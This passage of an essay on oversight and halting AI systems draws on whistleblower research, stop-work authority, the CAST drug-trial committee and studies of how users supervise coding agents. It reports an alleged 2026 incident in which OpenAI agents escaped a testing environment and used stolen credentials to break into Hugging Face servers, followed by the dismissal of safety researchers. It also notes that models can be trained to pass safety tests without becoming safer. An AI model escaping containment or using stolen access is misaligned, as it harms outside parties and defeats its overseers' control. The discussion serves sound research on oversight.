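Many of these findings concern what people say they would do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that the usual predictors were more strongly linked to the intention to report than to actual reporting. Batolas and colleagues pooled 22 experiments, all of which measured intentions. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, points out that researchers often repeat, without testing it, the worry that intentions don't predict behaviour.

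The federal survey allows a partial test because it asked about both intended and actual reporting. Fear of reprisal went with a weaker intention to report, but it had no detectable link with whether people who had seen wrongdoing reported it. Employees who doubted that they had enough proof, or that the matter was serious enough, were no less likely to say they would report, but each extra point of doubt went with 17 percent lower odds of having done so. People asked to imagine wrongdoing can assume it is obvious, while real witnesses often have to decide whether anything is wrong. Warnings about AI systems are likely to involve this kind of doubt, so an AI company might get more of them by lowering the standard of proof it expects than by promising its staff protection.

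However, the employees described their attitudes after they had chosen whether to report, and someone who kept quiet may remember the evidence as weaker than it was. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, knew of no study that had measured people's attitudes before any of them became whistleblowers.

### Making it part of the job

Auditors exposed only about a tenth of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, although their job is to examine companies' accounts. The company pays its auditor and can choose another. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client around that time, compared with about 15 percent of auditors at companies where somebody else exposed it. The auditors who exposed a fraud did not win noticeably more new clients afterwards.

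The auditors' share rose from 6 percent to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. A 2002 law gave employees new protections at about the same time, but Dyck and colleagues detected no effect from them. The comparison suggests that giving someone a duty to report works better than protecting anyone who chooses to. But the numbers are small, and the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in the same period must have frightened other auditors regardless of the new standard.

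Money also encouraged employees to report fraud. Under American law, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can collect between 15 and 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. In the sample, those who won these rewards collected $46.7 million on average.

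A reward on that scale could tempt people to report harmless things, which could lead to needless halts. Dyck and colleagues checked for this and found that a smaller share of suits were frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere. Few other researchers count mistaken reports. *The Sound of Silence*, a review by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, explicitly assumes that all the complaints it discusses are justified. This research can therefore show who speaks up, but not whose warnings are most often right.

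### Retaliation

The study by Dyck and colleagues included 27 employees who exposed frauds, about ten of whom stayed anonymous. Of those whose names came out, 82 percent said their employer had fired them, forced them to resign or significantly changed their duties. Many had to move to another industry, and often to another town. Several told reporters they would not do it again.

These were large public scandals, so the figure does not apply to an employee who quietly tells a supervisor about a problem. It relies on what the whistleblowers alleged, and nearly a third of them had also sued for wrongful dismissal. Some of those may have spoken out in revenge after losing their jobs. But people who speak up presumably expect to fare better than those who keep quiet, so the true risk for an average employee could be higher. Surveys of current staff can understate retaliation because they miss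 anyone the employer has already fired.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that a case's circumstances might predict retaliation better than the whistleblower's characteristics. The wrongdoer's rank is one such circumstance. Studies reviewed by Batolas and colleagues found that people who reported senior wrongdoers faced more retaliation, and that organizations were less likely to act against powerful wrongdoers. A warning about an AI system often implies criticism of the executive who launched it, so it may be riskier than reporting a colleague's improper expenses.

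### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside safety organization.

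A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company replied. Chan (2026) gives both accounts in an Associated Press story, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the three had done.

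Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

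These accounts don't settle who is right, and both could be partly true. A company may have a sound confidentiality rule and still enforce it in a way that frightens people who haven't broken it. The three said they feared that what OpenAI had told its staff and the public about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. It could have that effect whatever the company's motive, because colleagues who are unsure what the offence was can't be sure how to avoid it.

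The case also shows a weakness in making reporting part of someone's job. By his own account, Korbak had been assigned to talk to the outside investigators. But his employer still decided what he could tell them and how, and could fire him if it thought he had gone too far.

### The law in California

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them enough. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly addresses this problem. It forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

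The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on their response. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every three months. This last rule modestly reduces structural secrecy, since a warning can reach the board without passing through every manager in between. But three months is long enough that a company could release a model well before its directors read the warning.

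SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not protect a programmer who relies on the model all day and notices something alarming, unless safety is part of the job. California's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53's list of who can receive protected reports also leaves out journalists and independent evaluators such as METR. And because the law defines a catastrophic risk as roughly more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, an employee with three odd transcripts and a suspicion could not be confident of meeting the standard.

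### Whether outsiders are freer or only later

Some outsiders are clearly freer to speak. Among the journalists whom Dyck and colleagues followed, 18 percent of those who exposed a fraud had a better job a year later and none had a worse one. Among comparable journalists, 10 percent had a better job and 12 percent had a worse one. Auditors are also outsiders, but they lost clients. The difference seems to be who pays them. An outside evaluator that depends on an AI company for income or model access is in a position closer to the auditor's than to the journalist's.

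Outsiders often hear of a problem later than insiders do, and sometimes not at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that five employees know about a danger and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 41 percent. An outsider who reports every danger they learn of, but learns of only one in four without help from insiders, has a 25 percent chance. If a few dismissals cut each employee's chance of reporting to 5 percent, the insiders' combined chance drops to 23 percent. The outsider is then slightly more likely to report the danger than the insiders are, though the public is less safe than before. In practice the insiders would probably do worse than these figures, because people on a close team are likely to keep quiet together.

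Outsiders also learn much of what they know from insiders. METR could examine the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave it access and staff such as Korbak talked to it. If employees become afraid to talk, outside evaluators can still raise the alarm, but they will learn of fewer problems.

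## Stop-work authority and trial monitoring committees

Whistleblowers can report a danger, but few have the right to stop the work. Two long-established arrangements give that right, or something close to it, to very different people. In oil, gas and construction, stop-work authority gives it to any worker on the job. Drug trials rely on a committee of outsiders who never treat the patients but can see how many have died in each group.

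### Stopping from the shop floor

Sallman and Engler (2022) write in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* that the job should then stay stopped until someone has thoroughly investigated and dealt with the hazard. They wrote the guide for the United Steelworkers, an American union, after union members and managers at a Shell refinery in Louisiana had worked out such a process. In the version taught by OSHA Education Center, a training company, any worker may stop the job without permission, but work resumes only after a supervisor confirms that the right protections are in place.

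The right to stop work is often also a duty. API, the American oil industry's trade association, tells workers in *Stop Work Authority* that they have a "personal responsibility" for their own safety and that of the people around them. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) point out in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* that such a policy also lets an employer hold workers to account for an accident they did not prevent. JPT, an oil-industry journal, describes a paper that re-examined dangerous events in which investigators had named failure to stop work as a direct cause. The researchers traced each job backwards, looking for weaknesses in the stages before anyone on site had to decide whether to stop.

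Toyota's assembly line has a more graduated system. A worker who notices a fault or falls behind pulls a cord along the line, which lights a lamp on an overhead board and calls a team leader to help. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. If they have fixed the problem by then, the team leader pulls the cord again and the line continues. Otherwise that stretch of the line halts until they fix it. Because a pull doesn't stop the line immediately, a worker can pull the cord on slight suspicion, and a second person helps decide whether the problem justifies a halt.

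### What holds workers back

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. According to Havinga and colleagues' summary, the obstacles to stopping work included fear of others' reactions, disagreement about the risk, and doubts about the objector's credibility. Experience and job security also mattered. Support from managers and teammates helped, and so did a written policy, because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping. Weber and colleagues concluded that stopping depends on these circumstances as well as on a worker's willingness.

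Trade publications describe similar problems. A safety specialist quoted by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, said that people hesitate when they are new to a crew and colleagues tell them "this is how we've always done it". Experienced workers, according to an expert in Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, can become so comfortable that they no longer recognize a danger. A newcomer may therefore keep quiet about a hazard that a veteran, whom everyone would listen to, no longer notices.

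Some safety staff have no authority to stop work. In *Barriers of Occupational Safety Implementation in Infrastructure Projects*, a survey of the construction industry in the Gaza Strip, consultants and contractors ranked 20 management barriers to safety. Both groups' top-ranked barrier was the safety engineer's lack of significant powers, "such as stopping work when needed".

People in focus groups tend to remember the hard cases. David Provan, who worked on the gas-industry study, later said in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that his team had never watched anyone decide to stop.

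### Counting actual stops

Havinga spent three months observing work at a water utility, part of it riding in the trucks of six repair crews. He and his colleagues counted a stop whenever a crew decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members, or considered not doing so. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. There was at least one stop on more than half the days he observed.

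The crews saw nothing unusual in handing a job back to the dispatchers because it needed more people or better tools, would outlast the shift, or would cut off customers' water around dinner time. Nobody asked them to justify the decision. One operator called "zero harm" a motto, but said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

Written rules had much less effect. Crews were supposed to confirm every item on a safety checklist before hazardous work and cancel the job if they couldn't. All but one crew said some items were impossible, but they carried on because the next crew would have faced the same conditions. Havinga saw only one stop that followed from a checklist rule. The job turned out to be inside a rail corridor, where the crew needed a railway observer, and the operator knew this without opening the list.

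Crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water, when they had already dug a hole, or when the job was urgent and no other crew was free. Crews at the most remote depot more often heard what happened to the jobs they had handed back, and they were the most likely to mention the downsides of stopping.

Havinga and colleagues used a broad definition of a stop, and many of the stops they counted look like ordinary scheduling. Dispatchers sometimes expected a job to come back before the crew had reached it. The study also does not show whether the crews stopped the right jobs, and Havinga accepts that some stops are hard. The crew on Deepwater Horizon, for instance, could not hand the well to another crew and move on to the next job. Still, the crews in the study stopped readily when somebody else could finish the job, which is evidence against the idea that people who do the work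 are generally reluctant to stop it. If the same is true of AI, an embedded user's willingness to halt a system may depend heavily on whether the organization has kept another way of doing the work.

### How a data monitoring committee works

In a typical drug trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. A data monitoring committee checks the results as they accumulate. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) describes how these committees stay independent. Members represent neither the sponsor nor the investigators, have no investments in the sponsor, and receive ordinary consultants' fees. They can talk to the sponsor and investigators in an open session, but they review deaths and side effects by treatment group in a closed one, and generally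 nobody else sees those figures.

The committee can only recommend a halt. According to course slides from the University of Washington, committees typically meet once or twice a year, and the sponsor decides but almost always accepts their advice. Members are distant from the drug in most relevant ways, since they did not launch the trial, don't prescribe the drug, and lose nothing if it fails. But they have better information about the drug's effects than the doctors giving it to patients.

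Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5 percent standard will wrongly show an effect 5 percent of the time. With two equally spaced looks the figure is 8.3 percent, and with five it is about 14 percent. (DeMets and colleagues give nearly 19 percent for five looks, but that is the figure for ten.) Committees therefore set a stopping boundary in advance, which specifies how strong the evidence must be at each look.

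The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is one of the most widely used stopping rules. For five looks at the data and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the committee considers stopping at look k if the test statistic z is at least 2.04 × √(5/k). In two groups of equal size, z is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of total deaths. The table applies this rule to an imaginary trial that expects 300 deaths.

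| Look | Deaths so far | z required | Chance of reaching that z if the drug does nothing | Smallest split that crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 4.56 | about 1 in 200,000 | 48 to 12 |
| 2 | 120 | 3.23 | about 1 in 800 | 78 to 42 |
| 3 | 180 | 2.63 | about 1 in 120 | 108 to 72 |
| 4 | 240 | 2.28 | about 1 in 44 | 138 to 102 |
| 5 | 300 | 2.04 | about 1 in 24 | 168 to 132 |

The required gap is 36 deaths at every look. A gap that size is far more unusual among 60 deaths than among 300, so the boundary makes early stopping difficult. Committees treat the boundary as a guideline and also consider the quality of the data and evidence from other trials, but they agree on it before anyone knows the results. Thiokol's managers had no standard agreed in advance on the night before the Challenger launch.

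A committee can also formally treat a missed harm as worse than a needless stop by requiring less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In a trial of metoprolol for heart failure, the boundary for benefit was 3.5 standard errors at each interim look, while the boundary for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People whose hearts produce extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress these beats very well. Many doctors reasoned that the drugs must also save lives, though no randomized trial had shown it. By April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them. The cardiologist Maloney wrote in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs'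 ability to cause dangerous heart rhythms.

The trial, known as CAST, began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test these two drugs and a third, moricizine. According to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the investigators had designed the trial to look only for a benefit. Before it started, the monitoring committee asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm, although it did not expect to need one.

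In September 1988 the committee saw its first results, from 1,147 patients. There had been 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other, a split that chance alone would produce about once in 1,200 trials. To stay objective, the members had chosen to see the groups labeled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y", so they did not know whether the drugs seemed to be saving people or killing them. They could have asked which group was which, but the numbers were small and the trial was about long-term use, so they took no action and planned to meet again in six months.

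Staff at the trial's coordinating center kept checking the figures every month. In January 1989 they told the sponsor, a government health institute, that the gap between the groups had grown. The committee learned which group was which on 2 March, asked for checks of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths, and met in mid-April. By then the results had crossed its boundary for harm. The committee recommended stopping encainide and flecainide and told the sponsor the same day.

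The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the figures behind that decision. On the two drugs, 56 of 730 patients had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. That gap of 24 would not have crossed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary in the table, which also assumes 300 deaths, so the committee must have been using a boundary that was easier to cross early.

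The September decision is harder to judge. The figures of 3 and 19 would have crossed the harm boundary, but late reports changed them to 10 and 22, which would not have. Between that meeting and the end of March, the trial randomly assigned about 580 more patients to a drug or placebo. The members' choice not to know which group was which may have been harmful, because a committee that accepts weaker evidence of harm than of benefit needs to know which it is seeing.

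The committee let the moricizine part of the trial continue in a redesigned form. Everyone had previously taken a real drug during the short run-in before the main trial, so nobody could tell whether those first weeks were dangerous. The new design gave some patients a placebo during a two-week run-in. By July 1991, 15 people had died suddenly on moricizine during the run-in, compared with 3 on placebo, and the committee recommended stopping that drug too.

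### Why doctors had not noticed

A doctor with 20 patients like those in CAST would have an 88 percent chance of seeing at most one death in ten months if none of them took the drugs, and a 54 percent chance if all of them did. More than half of doctors whose patients all took the drugs would therefore see nothing unusual, even though the drugs made the death rate two and a half times as high.

Even a doctor who saw several deaths could blame the patients' damaged hearts rather than the drugs. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey of 65 university cardiologists, respondents were more willing to treat extra beats when the underlying heart disease was more severe, so the drugs went most readily to patients whose deaths would not have seemed unusual.

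Doctors saw reassuring signs. The extra beats disappeared from the heart recordings, and CAST admitted to its main phase only patients in whom this had happened. The later report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure or new heart attacks. The harm appeared only as extra deaths, and a doctor needed a comparison group to recognize them as extra.

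The doctors knew each patient far better than the committee did, but the decisive fact was a difference between two death rates, which nobody could see at the bedside. Hayek's argument for local knowledge therefore does not fit this case. Pride or habit may have made some of the doctors overconfident, but an open-minded doctor would have missed the harm too.

Many doctors were angry that they learned of the danger from newspapers and television while frightened patients were telephoning them. The Food and Drug Administration kept both drugs available for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias, which CAST had not studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended the warning to patients with other heart conditions, without direct evidence that flecainide harms them. If so, the halt was justified but also led doctors to avoid flecainide needlessly in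 some patients.

### Early warnings that faded

DeMets and colleagues also describe trials in which, unlike in CAST, early signs of harm were misleading. In a trial of hormone therapy for women with heart disease, the treated group had 1.8 times the risk of coronary heart disease after one year, but by four years the risks were almost equal. In a trial of atenolol for heart attacks, more treated patients died at first, and the difference just met the usual standard for statistical significance. The committee let the trial continue, and the drug eventually cut deaths by 15 percent among 16,000 patients. An early halt could have deprived many future patients of a useful treatment.

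Waiting can also lead to deaths. Vesnarinone, a heart-failure drug, had more than halved deaths in a small earlier trial. When a larger trial started to show the opposite, its committee let it continue until the evidence was firm, by which time 292 patients on the higher dose had died, compared with 242 on placebo. Another committee stopped its trial before the results met the agreed criteria. That trial was testing whether beta-carotene prevented cancer in smokers and asbestos workers, and a Finnish trial had just found similar signs of harm.

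### Which of these conditions AI systems meet

Stop-work authority suits dangers that one person can see on the spot, and some AI failures are like that. A programmer who sees a coding agent deleting the wrong files can interrupt it if the agent isn't too fast. An engineer can often pause a training run and later resume it from a saved copy. The clerk in the insurer's office can set aside a strange letter and write one by hand, but that stops only the one letter. To match Toyota's cord, the insurer would need a button that brings someone to look at the letter within minutes and holds back similar ones if nobody can explain it.

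It would also need something like the water utility's second crew. With too few clerks left to process claims by hand, a clerk there may have full authority to stop the system but know that doing so would leave claims unanswered.

Other AI harms are more like the deaths in CAST, because no single case looks suspicious. Suppose the old version of the insurer's system wrongly refuses 1 claim in 1,000 and the new version 2 in 1,000. A committee would need about 88 wrong refusals, or roughly 59,000 claims divided between the versions, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference in a single test. A clerk who handled 50 claims a day would need more than four years to see that many claims. A company that supplies hundreds of insurers might process them in days, and it could assign the two versions at random. AI companies are well placed to use this method for common harms, as long as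 someone finds out which refusals were wrong, which is much harder than counting deaths.

Independence is harder to arrange for AI, because outside evaluators such as METR depend on the company for access, whereas a trial's rules entitle its committee to the data from the start. A company could copy the trial model by promising a committee regular access to the raw results, agreeing on the stopping boundaries before release, and publishing any recommendation it refuses. The committee would also need to be able to meet at short notice, since an AI system could do a great deal of damage in the six months that CAST's committee allowed between meetings.

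Stopping boundaries work by comparing how often something happens, so they are little use against a catastrophe that must not happen even once. For such dangers, a committee would have to watch for warning signs, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous behaviour. This can go wrong, as it did in CAST, where suppressing extra heartbeats with these drugs killed people even though extra heartbeats did predict death. An AI company that trains a model until it passes the test may likewise improve the score without making the model safer.

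## People who use AI every day: surveys, usage records and withdrawals

Many programmers now do much of their daily work with AI. Users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it in 2026, according to its maker, Anthropic. Records of what these users approve and interrupt come closer than any evidence in the earlier sections to showing how daily use affects a person's readiness to stop a system.

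### How experienced users supervise an agent

Claude Code can ask permission before each action, or users can approve everything automatically and interrupt if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 used it in more than 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (the work it does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

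Automatic approval and interruptions can both rise because approving and interrupting are two ways of supervising the same work. A newcomer who reads each command before it runs has little left to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that every user interrupts 1 percent of turns when approving each step and 21 percent when approval is automatic. If automatic approval then grows from 20 to 40 percent of turns, interruptions rise from 5 to 9 percent, although nobody has become more watchful. A gap as wide as 1 to 21 percent is implausible, so part of the actual rise probably has another cause. Experienced users may have learned when to step in, or they may be attempting harder tasks.

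An interruption is also much less drastic than a halt. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent). People who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The comparison covers only those who signed up after 19 September 2025, so they had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the following February. Most people who were disappointed with the agent would have stopped using it long before then.

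In *SWE-chat*, Stanford researchers Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate of interruption in almost 18,000 sessions they collected from programmers who had agreed to make them public. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, for instance by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote practically all the code, but that code introduced 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves. Users still let security flaws through, perhaps because a program with a security hole usually runs normally.

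Habit is easier to see in how people answer approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed. Most requests are harmless, so approving nearly all of them may be reasonable. To find out whether people were still reading the requests, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each tester's coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

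This is good evidence of habituation within a single session. However, the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hasty to begin with. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check. Habit can't be the whole explanation, since testers let through about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on.

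By the measure in the earlier worked example, someone who refuses 3 percent of ordinary requests and 13.6 percent of dangerous ones has a d of about 0.8, slightly worse than the invented official who barely knew the system. The estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different groups of people, but it suggests that embedded users can lose their main advantage over outsiders when they face a stream of routine requests.

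### Whether practice improves judgment

Daily users might still judge an AI system better than people unfamiliar with it when they think carefully about its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The questions were hard enough that people in a trial run did no better than guessing. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

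When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and an unreliable one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw mistakes. Practice with an AI system therefore seems to improve judgment only when users find out whether its answers were right. Programmers get this feedback at once when a program crashes, but the insurer's clerk may never learn which refused claims were valid.

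Other experiments have compared people with more and less experience, though they define experience differently. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared people who had and had not used AI before, in cases where the AI disagreed with their first answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors' decisions about tutoring with those of people recruited online. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

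| Experience compared | Less experienced: wrong after wrong advice | More experienced: wrong after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier use of AI | 40.2% | 32.3% |
| Tutoring, in one version of the task | 75.5% | 66.0% |
| Reading mammograms, least and most experienced | 80.2% | 54.5% |

Experience helped in each comparison, but only the first row concerns experience with AI, while the others show that knowing the subject helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* likewise found that further training protected radiology residents against wrong AI estimates, though it included only 20 of them. A claims clerk has this kind of knowledge, which a distant official usually lacks. The protection it gives is limited, since the most experienced radiologists got about 82 percent of mammograms right without wrong advice and fewer than half with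 it.

The people in the first row who had used AI before were also more likely to reject good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 47.1 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for people new to AI. Much of their advantage therefore came from trusting the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. They were only slightly better at telling good advice from bad, accepting good advice 14.8 percentage points more often than bad, compared with 10.8 points for the newcomers.

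By contrast, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more on its advice in an event-planning task. The two results may differ because the participants or the tasks were different. Neither experiment randomly assigned people to become regular users.

It is also hard to make users more alert to an AI's errors without making them reject more good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials, and the advice they rejected was correct about two thirds of the time. The way the advice was displayed changed how readily they overrode the AI, but not how well they judged when to do so. With one display, they caught 43.8 percent of the AI's errors and followed 67.8 percent of its correct advice, compared with 35.4 percent and 77.4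 percent with another.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

A user who recognizes a danger must still be willing to give up the tool. METR (2026), the nonprofit that later investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, met this problem while trying to measure how much AI speeds up programming. It paid experienced developers to work on tasks of their own choosing and randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. METR started a new study that August, but more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One who had taken part in the first study told METR, "I really like using AI!"

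57 developers took part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

This made the results hard to interpret. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4 percent less for new recruits, but neither estimate rules out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing. Dependence on AI would similarly distort most studies that ask volunteers to give it up. The people who would find a halt hardest are the least likely to volunteer, so these studies will make halts look easier than they are.

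METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which must explain some of the refusals. Nobody had told the developers that the tools were dangerous, and someone who won't spend a day without AI when nothing is wrong might still give it up immediately if it were deleting customers' files. METR found that going without AI had become enough of a burden for some developers to turn down money for work on their own projects. That burden gives them a reason to hope that a warning is false.

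### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

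*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from those nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work. One user called it a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others were angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some users objected but not how many felt the same. None of these people had launched GPT-4o, so self-justification is unlikely to explain their protests.

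OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o six months later, with about two weeks' notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since improved its newer models in these respects, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by then, so this could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February anyway.

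The second withdrawal probably succeeded partly because most users had already moved to another model. The water-utility crews described earlier also found it easier to stop when somebody else could finish the job. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including the notice it gave and the replacement it offered, so it is unclear which mattered most. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, found that users also disputed whether the newer models were adequate replacements. For them, a model that scored higher on tests could still be worse for the work or conversation they had built around the old one.

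OpenAI did not present either withdrawal as an emergency safety measure, so the protesters were not knowingly defending a dangerous system. But the model had a history of safety concerns. Wu notes that OpenAI had rolled back an April 2025 update that made it too flattering, and that OpenAI later described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, a trait that makes a model harmful to some users may also make it harder to withdraw. Users who felt that GPT-4o had helped them knew something that OpenAI's usage figures could not show, but they could not know how the model affected strangers.

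The protesters had no authority over GPT-4o, but they kept it available for another six months by complaining to the people who did. Giving the decision to an executive who never uses the model would not remove this pressure, because that executive can still worry about losing subscribers.

### What users and non-users think

Surveys repeatedly find that people who use AI view it more favourably than people who don't. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had negative opinions of generative AI's abilities and impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive about both. But non-users made up only 6.5 percent of the sample. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) analysed an August 2024 survey of American adults and found that users had about 1.7 times the odds of giving a more favourable answer about AI's impact, after adjusting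 for age, education, income, politics and several other characteristics.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked the public and AI researchers about discouraging or banning AI systems that have experiences of their own, which is closer to a halt. Members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to this and less inclined to think such systems dangerous. Researchers who used it more were more supportive of developers trying to build such systems, but their use had no clear link with their other answers. Opposing a ban on a kind of machine that may not exist is very different from refusing to switch off a system that has just done something alarming.

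These gaps may reflect who chooses to use AI more than how using it affects them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of adults trust AI, and that 70 percent of those who trust it become users, compared with 30 percent of those who don't. Then 70 percent of users trust AI and only 30 percent of non-users do, even though using it changed nobody's mind. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* acknowledges that a single survey cannot show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. Researchers could settle the question by giving AI tools to randomly chosen people who don't yet use them and asking about their views a year later.

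Some people use AI but have little trust in it. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63 percent of Americans had used AI and 58 percent trusted it little or not at all. At least 21 percent of Americans must therefore be in both groups, which is at least a third of those who had used AI. These distrustful users may be occasional users, since only 23 percent of Americans used AI regularly.

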